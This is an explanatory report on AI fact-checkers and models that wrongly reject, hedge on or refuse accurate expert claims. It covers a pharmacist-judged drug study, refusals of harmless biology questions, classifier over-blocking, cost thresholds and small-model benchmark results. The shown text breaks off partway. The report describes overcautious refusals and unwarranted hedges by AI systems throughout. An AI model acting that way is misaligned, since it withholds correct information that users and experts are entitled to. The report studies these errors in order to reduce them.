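# Costs of AI systems wrongly treating accurate expert claims as misinformation

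## What it means to reject an accurate expert claim

AI systems now check facts, answer health questions and filter online posts. In doing so, they sometimes treat a statement that specialists know to be correct as false, unproven or off limits. This error is a false rejection. The opposite error, a false acceptance, occurs when a system endorses a false claim or lets it pass. False rejections can deprive readers of correct information and make the experts who supplied it appear to be spreading misinformation.

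### An antihistamine for infants

Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026), in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, had three pharmacists and two AI models judge 20 clinical statements, mostly about what drugs treat, when they are unsafe and what side effects they have. The pharmacists, working independently, judged ten true (for example, that mercaptopurine is used to keep Crohn's disease in remission) and ten false (for example, that trifluoperazine is safe for patients with phaeochromocytoma, an adrenal tumour). OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with them on all 20, and OpenBioLLM-70B, an open-source biomedical model, agreed on 19. OpenBioLLM-70B answered "False" to the true statement that chlorphenamine, a common antihistamine, can relieve allergy symptoms in children as young as one month, and added that the evidence did not support the claim.

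Nothing in that answer shows what led to it, but a system could easily make this mistake. Haleon's *Piriton Syrup*, the official UK product information for one brand of the drug, contains the line "Not recommended for children below 1 year". The NHS's *How and when to take chlorphenamine* advises that babies under one should take the drug only on a doctor's prescription. GPT-4o cited the British National Formulary for Children for use from one month, and the product information for the injection, which Medthority reproduces for healthcare professionals, gives a dose for ages one month to one year. These statements are all compatible, because a doctor can be right to prescribe the drug for a baby even when a parent would be wrong to buy the syrup for one. But a parent who checked such a prescription with OpenBioLLM-70B would have concluded that the doctor had no evidence for it.

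Setting the pharmacists' judgements against the model's verdicts gives a table with four cells.

| | Model accepts the claim | Model rejects the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists judge it true | 9 (correct) | 1 (false rejection) |
| Pharmacists judge it false | 0 (false acceptance) | 10 (correct) |

The false rejection rate is the share of all accurate claims that the system rejects, here one in ten. The share of flags that are wrong has a different denominator: of all the claims that the system flagged as false, it is the fraction that were in fact accurate, here one in eleven. The two nearly coincide only because Ryan and colleagues used equal numbers of true and false claims. Write *r* for the false rejection rate, *d* for the share of false claims that the system catches, and *b* for the base rate, meaning the share of incoming claims that are false. The share of flags that are wrong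 is then

$$\frac{r(1-b)}{r(1-b)+db}$$

Suppose *r* is 10% and the system catches every falsehood, and feed it 1,000 claims. If half of them are false, it flags 500 falsehoods and 50 truths, so about 9% of its flags are wrong. If only 5% are false, it flags 50 falsehoods and 95 truths, and roughly two flags in three are wrong. The system is the same in both cases. A stream of posts by practising pharmacists would presumably look more like the second. (Where to set the threshold, the estimated probability of falsehood above which a system flags a claim, depends on what each error costs.)

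Overall accuracy does not distinguish false rejections from false acceptances. OpenBioLLM-70B's 95% agreement would have been the same if it had got chlorphenamine right but wrongly passed trifluoperazine as safe. Some researchers report one type of error separately. *EAVer* (2026), which describes a system for checking long AI-written answers, gives a "False Support Rate", the fraction of unsupported claims that the system labels as supported. This is a false acceptance rate, and a low one does not rule out false rejections, since a system that labelled no claims as supported would score zero.

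This case is useful for defining terms, but not for estimating how often today's systems err. One error in ten is statistically compatible with a true error rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, and even GPT-4o's lack of errors on the ten true claims is compatible with a rate of 30%. Ryan and colleagues also ran their models in September 2024 and January 2025, and both models are now well behind current ones.

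The models were too lenient in a separate exercise in the same study. Both checked GPT-4o's advice to a woman who thought she might be pregnant while taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that can harm a fetus. Both gave every claim they found a rating of true. The pharmacists objected that the advice understated the importance of folic acid and that one passage told her to stop the drug only after a positive pregnancy test rather than at once.

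### Where in a system the rejection happens

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. When someone asks whether a claim is true, the model generates a likely answer from patterns in that text. It does not check sources unless someone has connected it to a search engine or a set of documents. It can therefore reject a true claim because its training text was out of date, or because that text contained more warnings about a drug than statements that the drug works. Developers also train models to decline dangerous requests, and a model can apply that training too widely.

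A safety classifier is a smaller model that screens requests or answers and blocks or reroutes some of them. It can do this without assessing whether a claim is true. If it flags the question, the main model may never answer it.

An automated fact-checking pipeline can fail in more places. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) divides the process into picking out claims worth checking, retrieving evidence, and predicting from that evidence whether the claim is true. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) describes the last two steps as a retriever and a verifier, which outputs "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information". If the retriever found only the Piriton syrup document, which contains a sentence that seems to refute the chlorphenamine claim, the verifier could reject the claim without misinterpreting the evidence.

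An AI fact-checker can fail to settle a claim even when it has retrieved the evidence it needs. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traced the evidence for 293 general-knowledge claims through a pipeline built on one fairly small open model. In the first test, the system searched only small stores of text that the benchmarks' annotators had already picked out, so the evidence was easy to find. With a single search per claim, the system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims on which the annotators had reached a definite verdict. In 33 of the 34, the model acting as judge had received complete evidence. The judge abstained in 15 of these cases. In the other 18 it reached a definite verdict, but a program then applied validation rules, intended as a safeguard, that overturned it.

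Better search could have corrected the verdict on at most one of those 34 claims. Some of the 34 were claims the system should have refuted, so not all of them are false rejections. The system accepts a verdict of "supported" only if the judge also reports that the evidence covers what the claim asserts. Pavlíček and colleagues describe this coverage test only for supporting verdicts, so it makes true claims harder to confirm without making false ones harder to refute. Search mattered once the evidence was hard to find. When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small stores with the full source collections, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points.

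### Four forms of rejection

The plainest form is a verdict of "false", as with chlorphenamine. Even there the form owed something to the set-up. The prompt for the 20 statements asked the models to assess the strength of the evidence and then allowed only "True" or "False" as an answer. OpenBioLLM-70B's stated reason, that the evidence did not support the claim, reads more like "unproven" than "untrue", and with a third option it might have landed there. (For the acne advice, the prompt did offer "uncertain".)

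That third option can also be wrong. An unwarranted hedge is a "not enough evidence" verdict, or a qualification, that the expert evidence does not justify. *Navigating the potential and pitfalls of large language models*, a review of research on models that are now old, cites a comparison in which ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 assessed the safety of non-prescription medicines and supplements for people with kidney disease. For supplements, both often answered "unknown toxicity". Data on supplements are limited, so some of those answers may have been right. A hedge is unwarranted only where experts or an established reference do have an answer. The review also cites work in which ChatGPT-3.5 exaggerated the risks of self-managed medication abortion. This is an unwarranted qualification, because a model can overstate a treatment's risks without denying that it is safe.

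A model can also refuse to answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes over-refusal, in which a model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones that resemble them on the surface. Its example is a programmer asking how to kill a Python process. A refused question often contains no claim to reject, but the user still loses the accurate answer that an expert would have given.

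In the last form, a platform attaches a warning label to a post or removes it. The other three forms mostly affect the person who asked the system, but everyone who sees a labeled post also sees the warning. The label appears next to the author's name, so it can harm an expert who has never used the system.

A test that counts only verdicts of "false" misses the other three forms, so a cautious system can score very well on it.

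### Untrue or dangerous

A system can reject a correct statement either because it treats the statement as false or because it treats the topic as dangerous. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) records a clear case of the second kind. Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, asked several models to research how saponin, a plant compound that breaks open mammalian cells, helps to remove human material from clinical samples before genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Every other model answered, and Quick scored two of the answers at 85%. The case is limited to one prompt on one day, but it involved no dispute over facts.

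Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has openly accepted false rejections. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that legitimate users would have queries wrongly blocked. It reasoned that misuse of such a capable model in biology could be catastrophic, and that a broad block let everyone else have the model weeks or months sooner. As a safety margin, the classifier was set to block some requests that were very likely harmless. Fact-checkers are not designed with a similar margin for labelling claims false when they are very likely true.

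These errors need different remedies. A system that judged the chlorphenamine claim untrue needs better sources or needs to read them better. More evidence would not help with Quick's question, because its accuracy was never in doubt. Anthropic instead rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, consulted experts on the changes, and retrained it. This cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic also runs a verification programme that gives life scientists looser safeguards. Questions about virology, toxicology and drug design still trigger the block in many cases.

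The user may also lose less, because when the biology classifier fires on Fable 5, a less capable model usually takes over and may well answer correctly.

Text the user never wrote can also trigger a danger-based block. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, paired harmless questions, including medical ones, with retrieved documents containing harmful passages and found that the documents could trigger a refusal. Anthropic confirms in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* that its classifiers check search results and files as well as the user's message. A fact-checking pipeline that searches the web for evidence about a toxin could be blocked this way before it reaches a verdict.

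At Fable 5's launch in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests and triggered in less than 5% of sessions. This figure counts both justified and mistaken triggers as a share of all sessions. Most of those sessions presumably had nothing to do with biology, so a biologist could be blocked every day with little effect on the overall figure. It also doesn't measure the false rejection rate or the share of flags that are wrong.

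### What makes a claim an accurate expert claim

Calling a rejection false requires a reference standard, usually a clinical guideline, a systematic review (a study that gathers and weighs all the research on a question), or the agreement of a panel. The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) offers a workable principle behind all three. It defines misinformation about science as information that asserts or implies claims "inconsistent with the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time", where weight covers both the quality and quantity of evidence. By the same measure, an accurate expert claim is one that agrees with the weight of that evidence. The committee left harm out of its definition, which separates accuracy from danger. Many others include harm in theirs. Some researchers require a claim to be both false and potentially harmful,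 and potential harm often drives the moderation policies of social media platforms.

The panel in the chlorphenamine case was a modest standard for accuracy. Its three pharmacists, one of them the study's lead author, searched Google and PubMed and judged the sources themselves. Ryan and colleagues concede that expert fact-checking is imperfect and that guidelines and reviews often conflict. These limitations hardly matter for a routine fact about an old antihistamine, but they matter a great deal for some other claims.

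Specialists have argued for decades over whether mammograms should start at 40 or at 50, and some have accused the other side, in peer-reviewed journals, of spreading misinformation. The National Academies' committee found that the data support either recommendation. One side gives priority to finding cases, while the other wants to avoid overdiagnosis and save scarce resources. A system that marked either position as false would be making a value judgment. It would be equally wrong to count every failure to endorse one expert's side as a false rejection, so even an eminent specialist's opinion is a poor reference standard on its own.

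A claim's literal accuracy also doesn't settle whether it misleads people. Doctors routinely call anticoagulants "blood thinners", which is factually incorrect but helps patients understand what the drugs are for. A checker that reads claims literally would flag the term. The *Washington Post* headline "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of COVID deaths" was true, since most of the people at highest risk had been vaccinated, but vaccine opponents spread it as a sign that the vaccines did not work. A warning label would have correctly flagged that implication, which is misinformation by the committee's definition, but it would also have wrongly flagged an accurate sentence.

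Claims whose status changes over time are even harder to classify. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the consensus was that the virus spread through surfaces, but it shifted to airborne transmission as evidence built up. A scientist who argued for airborne spread at the start contradicted the accepted evidence but turned out to be right. Because the definition includes the words "at the time", flagging the scientist then would not count as a false rejection, but it would after the consensus had shifted, even if the system flagged the claim because its training text was older. This rule is clear enough to use for scoring, but it leaves out a cost, because the early flag would also have discouraged a correct idea. The National Academies add that the bodies that establish consensus have power and biases of their own, and that dissenters may lack the platforms to answer them.

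## Weighing a wrong flag against a missed falsehood

Developers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. For example, one hypothetical fact-checking system might flag 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones, while a stricter system flags 97% of false claims and 25% of true ones. Which system is better depends on how harmful a missed falsehood is compared with a wrong flag, and on what share of the incoming claims are false.

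### The cost threshold

Start with a single claim. Let *p* be the probability that it is false, $C_R$ the cost of rejecting it if it is true, and $C_A$ the cost of accepting it if it is false. Correct verdicts cost nothing. Flagging the claim is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is $(1-p)C_R$. Passing it has an expected cost of $pC_A$. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,C_R < p\,C_A, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C_R}{C_R+C_A}$$

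If a wrong flag and a missed falsehood are equally bad, the system should flag any claim that is more likely false than true. If a missed falsehood is nine times as bad as a wrong flag, the system should flag any claim with more than a 10% chance of being false, including one that is 85% likely to be true. If a wrong flag is nine times as bad, it should flag only claims that are more than 90% likely to be false.

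Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the rule that any choice between two verdicts should go to the one with the lower expected cost. Elkan's example is a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. Anthropic's decision to block biology requests that were very likely harmless follows the same logic, though the concern there is danger rather than falsehood.

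The costs need not be money. Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. But they must all be measured from the same baseline, which is easy to get wrong. Someone who counts the harm from a missed falsehood as a cost, and also counts preventing that harm as a benefit of a correct flag, has counted it twice. When correct verdicts also have costs, only the differences matter, so $C_R$ is the cost of flagging a true claim minus the cost of letting it through. Letting through an accurate but misleading story about vaccines does some harm, which makes $C_R$ smaller.

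The rule also works only if *p* is accurate. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) works through a medical screening case in which a missed illness counts as twice as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at one third. One group of patients has a 40% chance of being ill, so the model should flag them, and doing so cuts the expected loss by 17% compared with a threshold of one half. An overconfident version of the model puts that group's chance at 23%, so it flags none of them and loses the entire 17% reduction. A fact-checker with badly calibrated probabilities could go wrong in the same way, even if its developers had carefully weighted the two kinds of error.

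### When the system can abstain

Now let the system also answer "not enough evidence", a third verdict with a cost of its own, $C_N$. The general rule, as *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025) states it, is to abstain whenever the best of the other options has a higher expected cost than abstaining. For a fact-checker, that means abstaining when

$$\frac{C_N}{C_A} < p < 1-\frac{C_N}{C_R}$$

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong flag, 10 for a missed falsehood and 0.5 for an abstention. If the system couldn't abstain, it would flag every claim with more than a 9% chance of being false. If it can abstain, it passes claims below 5%, abstains between 5% and 50%, and flags only those above 50%. It therefore abstains on many true claims that it would otherwise have called false.

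The abstention band disappears if the loss from abstaining is too high. When both kinds of error carry the same loss, this happens once the loss from abstaining reaches half the loss from an error. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) attributes this result to Chow's 1970 work.

Treating abstention as equally harmful for every claim is a simplification, because the harm depends on whether the claim is true. Suppose that answering "not enough evidence" does a fraction α of the harm of a wrong flag when the claim is true, and a fraction β of the harm of a missed falsehood when it is false. At the threshold where flagging and passing a claim have equal expected harm, abstaining has α + β times that harm, so it is worthwhile only if α + β is below 1. If readers take "not enough evidence" as a polite "false" (α = 0.8) and half the harm of a falsehood still occurs (β = 0.5), the sum is 1.3 and the system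 should never abstain.

Developers can also penalize needless abstention when they test a model. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) scored 20 language models on 15,000 questions, half of which a model should decline because they lack information or rest on a false premise. A correct answer or a justified refusal earned one point, a wrong answer lost *L* points depending on how serious the error would be, and a needless refusal lost two. When *L* = 10, the best policy is to answer if the answer has at least a 73% chance of being correct. Without the penalty for needless refusals, that threshold would be 91%. More accurate models did not always score higher. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for GPT-5, but it scored slightly lower because it declined fewer of the questions it should have declined.

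It would be convenient if a developer could simply write the costs into the prompt. The evidence on this is discouraging. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 leading models of the time questions from three benchmarks, one of them medical, and told them the penalty for a wrong answer. They almost never abstained, even when the penalty rose from 1 to 100. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found the opposite habit in small open models with the same underlying fault. A line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%, but with that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The models were reacting to the wording and ignoring the number. (Moon notes that four frontier models in earlier work did abstain more as the threshold rose, though at high thresholds they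 still scored worse than a model that never answers.)

Alternatively, a separate program can read the model's confidence and apply the threshold. In Moon's tests, this worked better at a threshold of 50%. But when Moon calibrated the confidence scores on one set of questions and used them on another, the program did worse at a threshold of 75% than the plain instruction to answer or abstain.

### Discernment and response tendency

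A system can make fewer false rejections because it tells true from false better, or merely because it flags less. Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of human perception, separates the two. It assumes that each claim gives the system some amount of evidence of falsehood. False claims give more on average, but the two bell curves overlap, and the system flags everything above a cut-off. Discernment, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the curves in units of their spread. Response tendency, *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses these measures to study when language models act and when they hold back. With *d* (no prime) for the share of false claims that the system catches and *r* for its false rejection rate, they are

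$$d' = z(d) - z(r), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[z(d) + z(r)\bigr]$$

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.282 and 10% becomes −1.282. System A has a *d′* of 1.282 + 1.282, or 2.56, and a *c* of 0. For system B, 97% becomes 1.881 and 25% becomes −0.674. Its *d′* is also 2.56, but its *c* is negative, at −0.60, which indicates a bias toward flagging.

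B catches more falsehoods than A, but it is no better at telling them from accurate claims. A's developers could get B's results by lowering A's cut-off for flagging a claim, without improving its sources or reasoning. *FactGuard* (2026), a detector of misinformation in videos, has a similar setting. Raising its penalty on false positives made its flags more reliable but let somewhat more false videos through.

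Common measures of calibration can hide the difference between poor discernment and a badly placed cut-off. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, compared how well three small models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones over 168,000 trials. Mistral had clearly better discernment than Llama-3-Instruct (1.97 against 1.39) but a slightly worse calibration error. Choosing between them by calibration error would therefore favour Llama-3-Instruct, even though Mistral mainly needed a different cut-off.

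The two bell curves differed in width in all 42 of Cacioli's conditions, although the simple formulas assume they are equally wide. This could change the comparison between A and B. When the curves are equally wide, loosening the cut-off raises *z*(*d*) and *z*(*r*) by the same amount. If *z*(*d*) rose only 0.6 times as fast as *z*(*r*), which is within the range Cacioli found, loosening A until it flagged 25% of true claims would bring its catch rate to 95%, below B's 97%. B would then have slightly better discernment after all. Settling this would require testing each system at several cut-offs rather than one.

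### How the base rate changes the choice

Give both systems 1,000 claims, first with 50 false ones among them and then with 500.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| **50 false claims in 1,000** | | |
| True claims wrongly flagged | 95 | 237.5 |
| False claims missed | 5 | 1.5 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 68% | 83% |
| **500 false claims in 1,000** | | |
| True claims wrongly flagged | 50 | 125 |
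| False claims missed | 50 | 15 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 10% | 20% |

When 5% of the claims are false, moving from A to B catches 3.5 more falsehoods at the price of 142.5 more wrong flags. B is the better choice only if a missed falsehood costs more than about 41 times as much as a wrong flag. When half the claims are false, the same move catches 35 more falsehoods for 75 wrong flags, and a ratio of just over 2 is enough. For any base rate *b*, B is better when

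$$\frac{C_A}{C_R} > \frac{(0.25-0.10)(1-b)}{(0.97-0.90)\,b}$$

Among claims from competent specialists, perhaps 1% would be false. The ratio would then have to exceed 212.

This agrees with the threshold for a single claim. If B flags everything that A flags and 146 more claims, 3.5 of those extra claims, or 2.4%, are false. A cost ratio of 41 gives a threshold of 1/42, also 2.4%.

A itself may be too strict. At a base rate of 5% it makes 100 errors, while a system that flagged nothing would make 50. If both errors cost the same, it would be better to switch A off, and A only earns its place once a missed falsehood costs about 2.1 times as much as a wrong flag. Better still would be to keep A's discernment and move its cut-off. Under the equal-width assumption, the best position is

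$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{(1-b)\,C_R}{b\,C_A}$$

If a missed falsehood is as bad as a wrong flag and 5% of claims are false, this gives a *c* of about 1.15. The system would then catch only 55% of the falsehoods but wrongly flag fewer than 1% of the true claims, making about 30 errors in all. A's actual setting is ideal when a missed falsehood is 19 times as bad as a wrong flag, and B's when it is about 89 times as bad.

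A change of base rate also changes what a system's probabilities mean. Elkan shows how to convert them when the mix of true and false claims has changed but the kinds of claims within each group have not. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones. For example, if a system calibrated on a test set that is half false rates a claim 90% likely to be false, the odds are 9 to 1. In a stream where 5% of claims are false, they fall to 9 to 19, or a probability of 32%. A system that flagged at 50% would wrongly keep flagging such claims unless someone corrected its probabilities. The new base rate has to come from the population the system will serve. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) gives the same warning about diagnostic tests, because the mix of cases in a study reflects the researchers' sampling.

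Telling the model the base rate is not a dependable substitute. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) told language models the base rate and had them judge whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Models that had only their initial training on text adjusted their answers too little, while most of the versions trained further to act as assistants adjusted too much.

Both base rates in the table resemble real ones. Estimates put unreliable sources at about 5% or less of people's online news in the United States and Europe. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied posts on X that users had asked Grok, the platform's AI assistant, to check. Of the posts that got a definite verdict, Grok judged only 51% true. Grok's verdicts are not a reference standard, but if they are even roughly right, a cut-off that suits a checker answering users who doubt a post would be much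 too strict for one that screens a whole news feed.

### What goes into the two costs

A false rejection can deprive readers of correct information and lead them to put off treatment. The expert spends time contesting the flag and may lose readers' trust. When the flagged claim corrects an official mistake, as early arguments for the airborne spread of COVID-19 did, the mistake lasts longer. A false acceptance can lead to illness, death, medical bills and money wasted on useless treatments.

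Researchers have estimated parts of $C_A$, and the numbers are large. In *Misinformation about COVID-19 Vaccines Cost the United States $2 Billion from Hospitalizations*, Higgins, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated the 2021 US epidemic with and without the vaccine hesitancy they attribute to misinformation. In the simulation, that hesitancy added 2.3 million cases, 66,000 hospital stays, 45,000 deaths and 2 billion dollars in hospital costs. For Canada, the Council of Canadian Academies' *Fault Lines* (2023) estimates that misinformation contributed to the hesitancy of 2.35 million people between March and November 2021. According to Global News (2023), the report also estimates a toll of at least 2,800 deaths and 300 million dollars in hospital costs.

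These figures are totals for all the misinformation in a country over many months, and they depend on how much of the hesitancy the modellers attribute to misinformation. They can't be used as $C_A$ in the formula, which is the harm from one more false claim getting past one system. That harm is far smaller and much harder to estimate.

On the other side, the best-measured part of $C_R$ is lost belief in accurate information. Wack and Warren cite survey experiments by Hoes and colleagues in which fact-checks and media-literacy lessons reduced belief in falsehoods but also made factual information less credible. Those experiments concern the side effects of interventions in general. Wrong flags get less attention. Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues (2026) observe that most studies of interventions assume ideal conditions, for example by showing warnings only on actual misinformation. Survey experiments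 of this kind would not detect delayed care or experts' lost hours, so researchers would have to look for those in patients' records and in how experts spend their working time.

In practice, people who set thresholds have to make assumptions about how much harm some errors do. Lei and colleagues chose their two-point penalty for a needless refusal and then tested other values. They had AI judges compare questions four at a time to determine how serious each error was, and checked a selection of these judgments against human ratings.

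The costs also vary by claim, so a single threshold for all of them is hard to defend. The public seems to agree. In the survey experiment reported in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Americans were more willing to remove a false post when its consequences were severe.

### The argument from rarity

Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, argue that most of the available gains lie in getting people to believe reliable information. They simulated 1,000 people reading news, 5% of it from unreliable sources. Drawing on earlier experiments, they assumed that people accept 60% of reliable items and 30% of unreliable ones. Their score is reliable items accepted minus unreliable items accepted, as a percentage of all items. The starting score is 57 − 1.5 = 55.5.

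If an intervention stopped people from accepting any misinformation, the score would rise by only 1.5 points, because there was so little misinformation to begin with. Raising the acceptance of reliable news from 60% to 61% would add 0.95 points. Acerbi and colleagues report that the two interventions are equally good. By their own formula, acceptance of reliable news would have to rise by about 1.6 percentage points to match the perfect intervention, but this hardly weakens the argument. Even if people accepted 90% of misinformation, a rise of about five points would still be enough.

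They also tested a case in which misinformation erodes trust in reliable news. Even when this effect was a hundred times as strong as the opposite one, a small gain in the acceptance of reliable news did more good than wiping out belief in misinformation. Their claim is about where additional effort should go, and they do not conclude that anyone should stop fighting misinformation, which may be rare because of those efforts.

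Later evidence on readers supports the same conclusion. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled experiments from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in total. People told true news from false quite well, but they were better at recognising false items as false than true items as true. So there is more room to raise belief in true news than to lower belief in false news.

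Systems A and B both lower this score if readers reject whatever a system flags and otherwise behave as in the simulation. Per 1,000 items, A stops 13.5 acceptances of false items but also 57 acceptances of true ones, so the score falls from 55.5 to about 51. With B it falls to about 43. On average, a wrong flag prevents 0.6 acceptances of a true item, and a missed falsehood leads to 0.3 acceptances of a false one. By the threshold formula, a system should therefore flag only items that are at least two-thirds likely to be false. Only about a third of the items A flags are false.

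All of this assumes that an accepted falsehood does exactly as much harm as an accepted truth does good. Acerbi and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out extraordinarily damaging falsehoods. An accepted falsehood would have to do 4.2 times as much harm as an accepted truth does good for A to break even, and about 81 times as much for B to beat A.

### Costly medical falsehoods

*A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions* (Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2023) starts from the view that misinformation can be costly to individuals and societies, with health behaviour as its example. The US figures allow a rough estimate of the cost of a medical falsehood. Two billion dollars for 66,000 hospital stays is about 30,000 dollars a stay. If a missed falsehood about a vaccine puts one reader in 1,000 in hospital, it costs about 30 dollars per reader in hospital bills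 alone. At a base rate of 5%, A is then worth running if a wrong flag costs each reader less than about 14 dollars, which seems likely for many claims. B is preferable to A only if a wrong flag costs less than about 75 cents. There were also two deaths for every three hospital stays, and including them would raise both limits many times over. B could then be justified even if its wrong flags were fairly expensive.

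But if the falsehood sends one reader in 100,000 to hospital, all these limits shrink a hundredfold. Researchers dispute how strongly false claims change behaviour, as Mercier and the psychologist Sander van der Linden did in Undark's podcast *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024). Acerbi and colleagues cite evidence that much misinformation, including some about COVID-19, has minimal effects. That is hard to reconcile with 45,000 deaths, unless a small number of falsehoods cause most of the harm.

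Acerbi and colleagues also reply that any falsehood can be countered by a true statement, so believing the truth does as much good as believing the falsehood does harm. If a false claim that a vaccine is useless keeps people from getting it, a wrong flag on the accurate claim that it works can do the same. High stakes then raise $C_R$ and $C_A$ together, and the threshold stays near one half. This seems right when the true claim directly contradicts the falsehood. It fails when a strict system would mistakenly flag ordinary facts that don't counter a dangerous falsehood, such as which antihistamine relieves an allergy. A reader who misses one of those facts because of a wrong flag may only have to call a pharmacist.

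A high $C_A$ also supports the argument only up to a point. At a base rate of 5%, the formula favours flagging every claim over using B once a missed falsehood costs more than 475 times as much as a wrong flag. Readers would soon ignore a system that flagged everything, and its flags would prevent nothing. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats the cost of a wrong flag as fixed, when each one may also make readers less likely to believe the correct flags.

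A developer can avoid much of this by setting a different flagging threshold for each type of claim. One false statement that the pharmacists judged in Ryan and colleagues' study, "trifluoperazine is safe for patients with phaeochromocytoma", is a good candidate for a very low threshold, since believing it could endanger a patient. The true statement that trifluoperazine is unsafe for those patients needs a very high threshold, because wrongly flagging it could lead to the same injury.

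## Tests of AI verdicts on scientific claims and papers

The most direct way to measure how often AI systems reject accurate claims is to give them claims that experts have already settled. Most of these tests use single sentences. A few use whole papers, where a false rejection means reporting an error the paper does not contain.

### From a claim to a verdict

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) compared three small open models on 2,035 claims from two collections. SciFact pairs scientific claims with the abstracts of research papers, and CliniFact does much the same for claims from clinical research. The paired text supports 858 of the claims, contradicts 152 and does not settle the other 1,025.

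Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues' pipeline first scores every sentence of the text for relevance to the claim, using two methods. In the first, a small language model converts the claim and the sentence into lists of numbers and measures how close the lists are, which picks up similar meanings in different words. The second, BM25, measures overlap in the words themselves. The final score is 90% the first and 10% the second, a mix they chose because it worked best on a separate set of claims.

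The pipeline then keeps only the five highest-scoring sentences. The model receives the claim and these sentences, with instructions to ignore outside information and to watch for numbers, units and qualifiers such as "approximately". It outputs "support", "contradict" or "not enough evidence".

The reference standard is therefore what the text supports, which is narrower than what is true. A model may have learned in training that an antihistamine is suitable for infants, but "not enough evidence" is still the correct answer if the text never mentions infants.

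### Cautious and lenient models

Qwen3 8B answered "not enough evidence" for 289 of the 858 supported claims (33.7%), and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 206 (24.0%). Mistral 7B made this mistake less often but wrongly endorsed many other claims. The table gives the published counts, plus some figures, marked "about", calculated from the published precision and recall.

| | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
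|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims answered "not enough evidence" | 34% | 24% | about 13% |
| Supported claims answered "contradict" | about 3% | about 2% | about 5% |
| All other claims answered "support" | 3% | 8% | 20% |

Nearly all of Qwen3's false rejections are unwarranted hedges. The model failed to confirm 37% of the claims that the text supports, but a test that counted only "contradict" verdicts would put its false rejection rate at about 3%. The same test would rank Mistral worst of the three models, although Mistral confirmed the most supported claims.

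Signal detection theory helps to explain the differences. If any answer other than "support" counts as a flag, Qwen3 has somewhat better discernment than Mistral (*d′* of about 2.2 against 1.8) but a much stricter cut-off (*c* of about −0.8 against roughly zero). Under the usual equal-width assumption, Qwen3 with Mistral's cut-off would have rejected about 13% of the supported claims instead of 37%. Most of its false rejections therefore result from its strict cut-off, and a developer could remove many of them without improving the model, though this would increase false acceptances.

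Some of the hedges may have been correct given the five sentences the model saw. For 94% of the SciFact claims used for tuning, those sentences included at least one that annotators had marked as evidence, so poor retrieval should explain only a small part of the problem there. There is no such check for CliniFact, which supplied about two thirds of the supported claims.

The models are also very small. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues ran compressed versions of them on a laptop graphics card and switched off Qwen3's step-by-step reasoning. The rates are weak evidence of how a leading model would handle a whole paper. They are more relevant to cheap, high-volume screening, where a developer might well choose a model of this size.

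### Why a second opinion made things worse

Adding a second checker lowered accuracy by five or six percentage points for all three models tested by Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues, who had expected it to reduce mistakes. The system answered "support" or "contradict" only if both checkers agreed, and "not enough evidence" otherwise.

The second checker was DeBERTa, an older and smaller kind of model. It reads one sentence at a time and estimates the probability that the sentence supports the claim, contradicts it or is neutral. The researchers left out the neutral probabilities when combining the five sentences, so that four irrelevant sentences could not outweigh one relevant one. They then compared support with contradiction and required one side to reach 52%.

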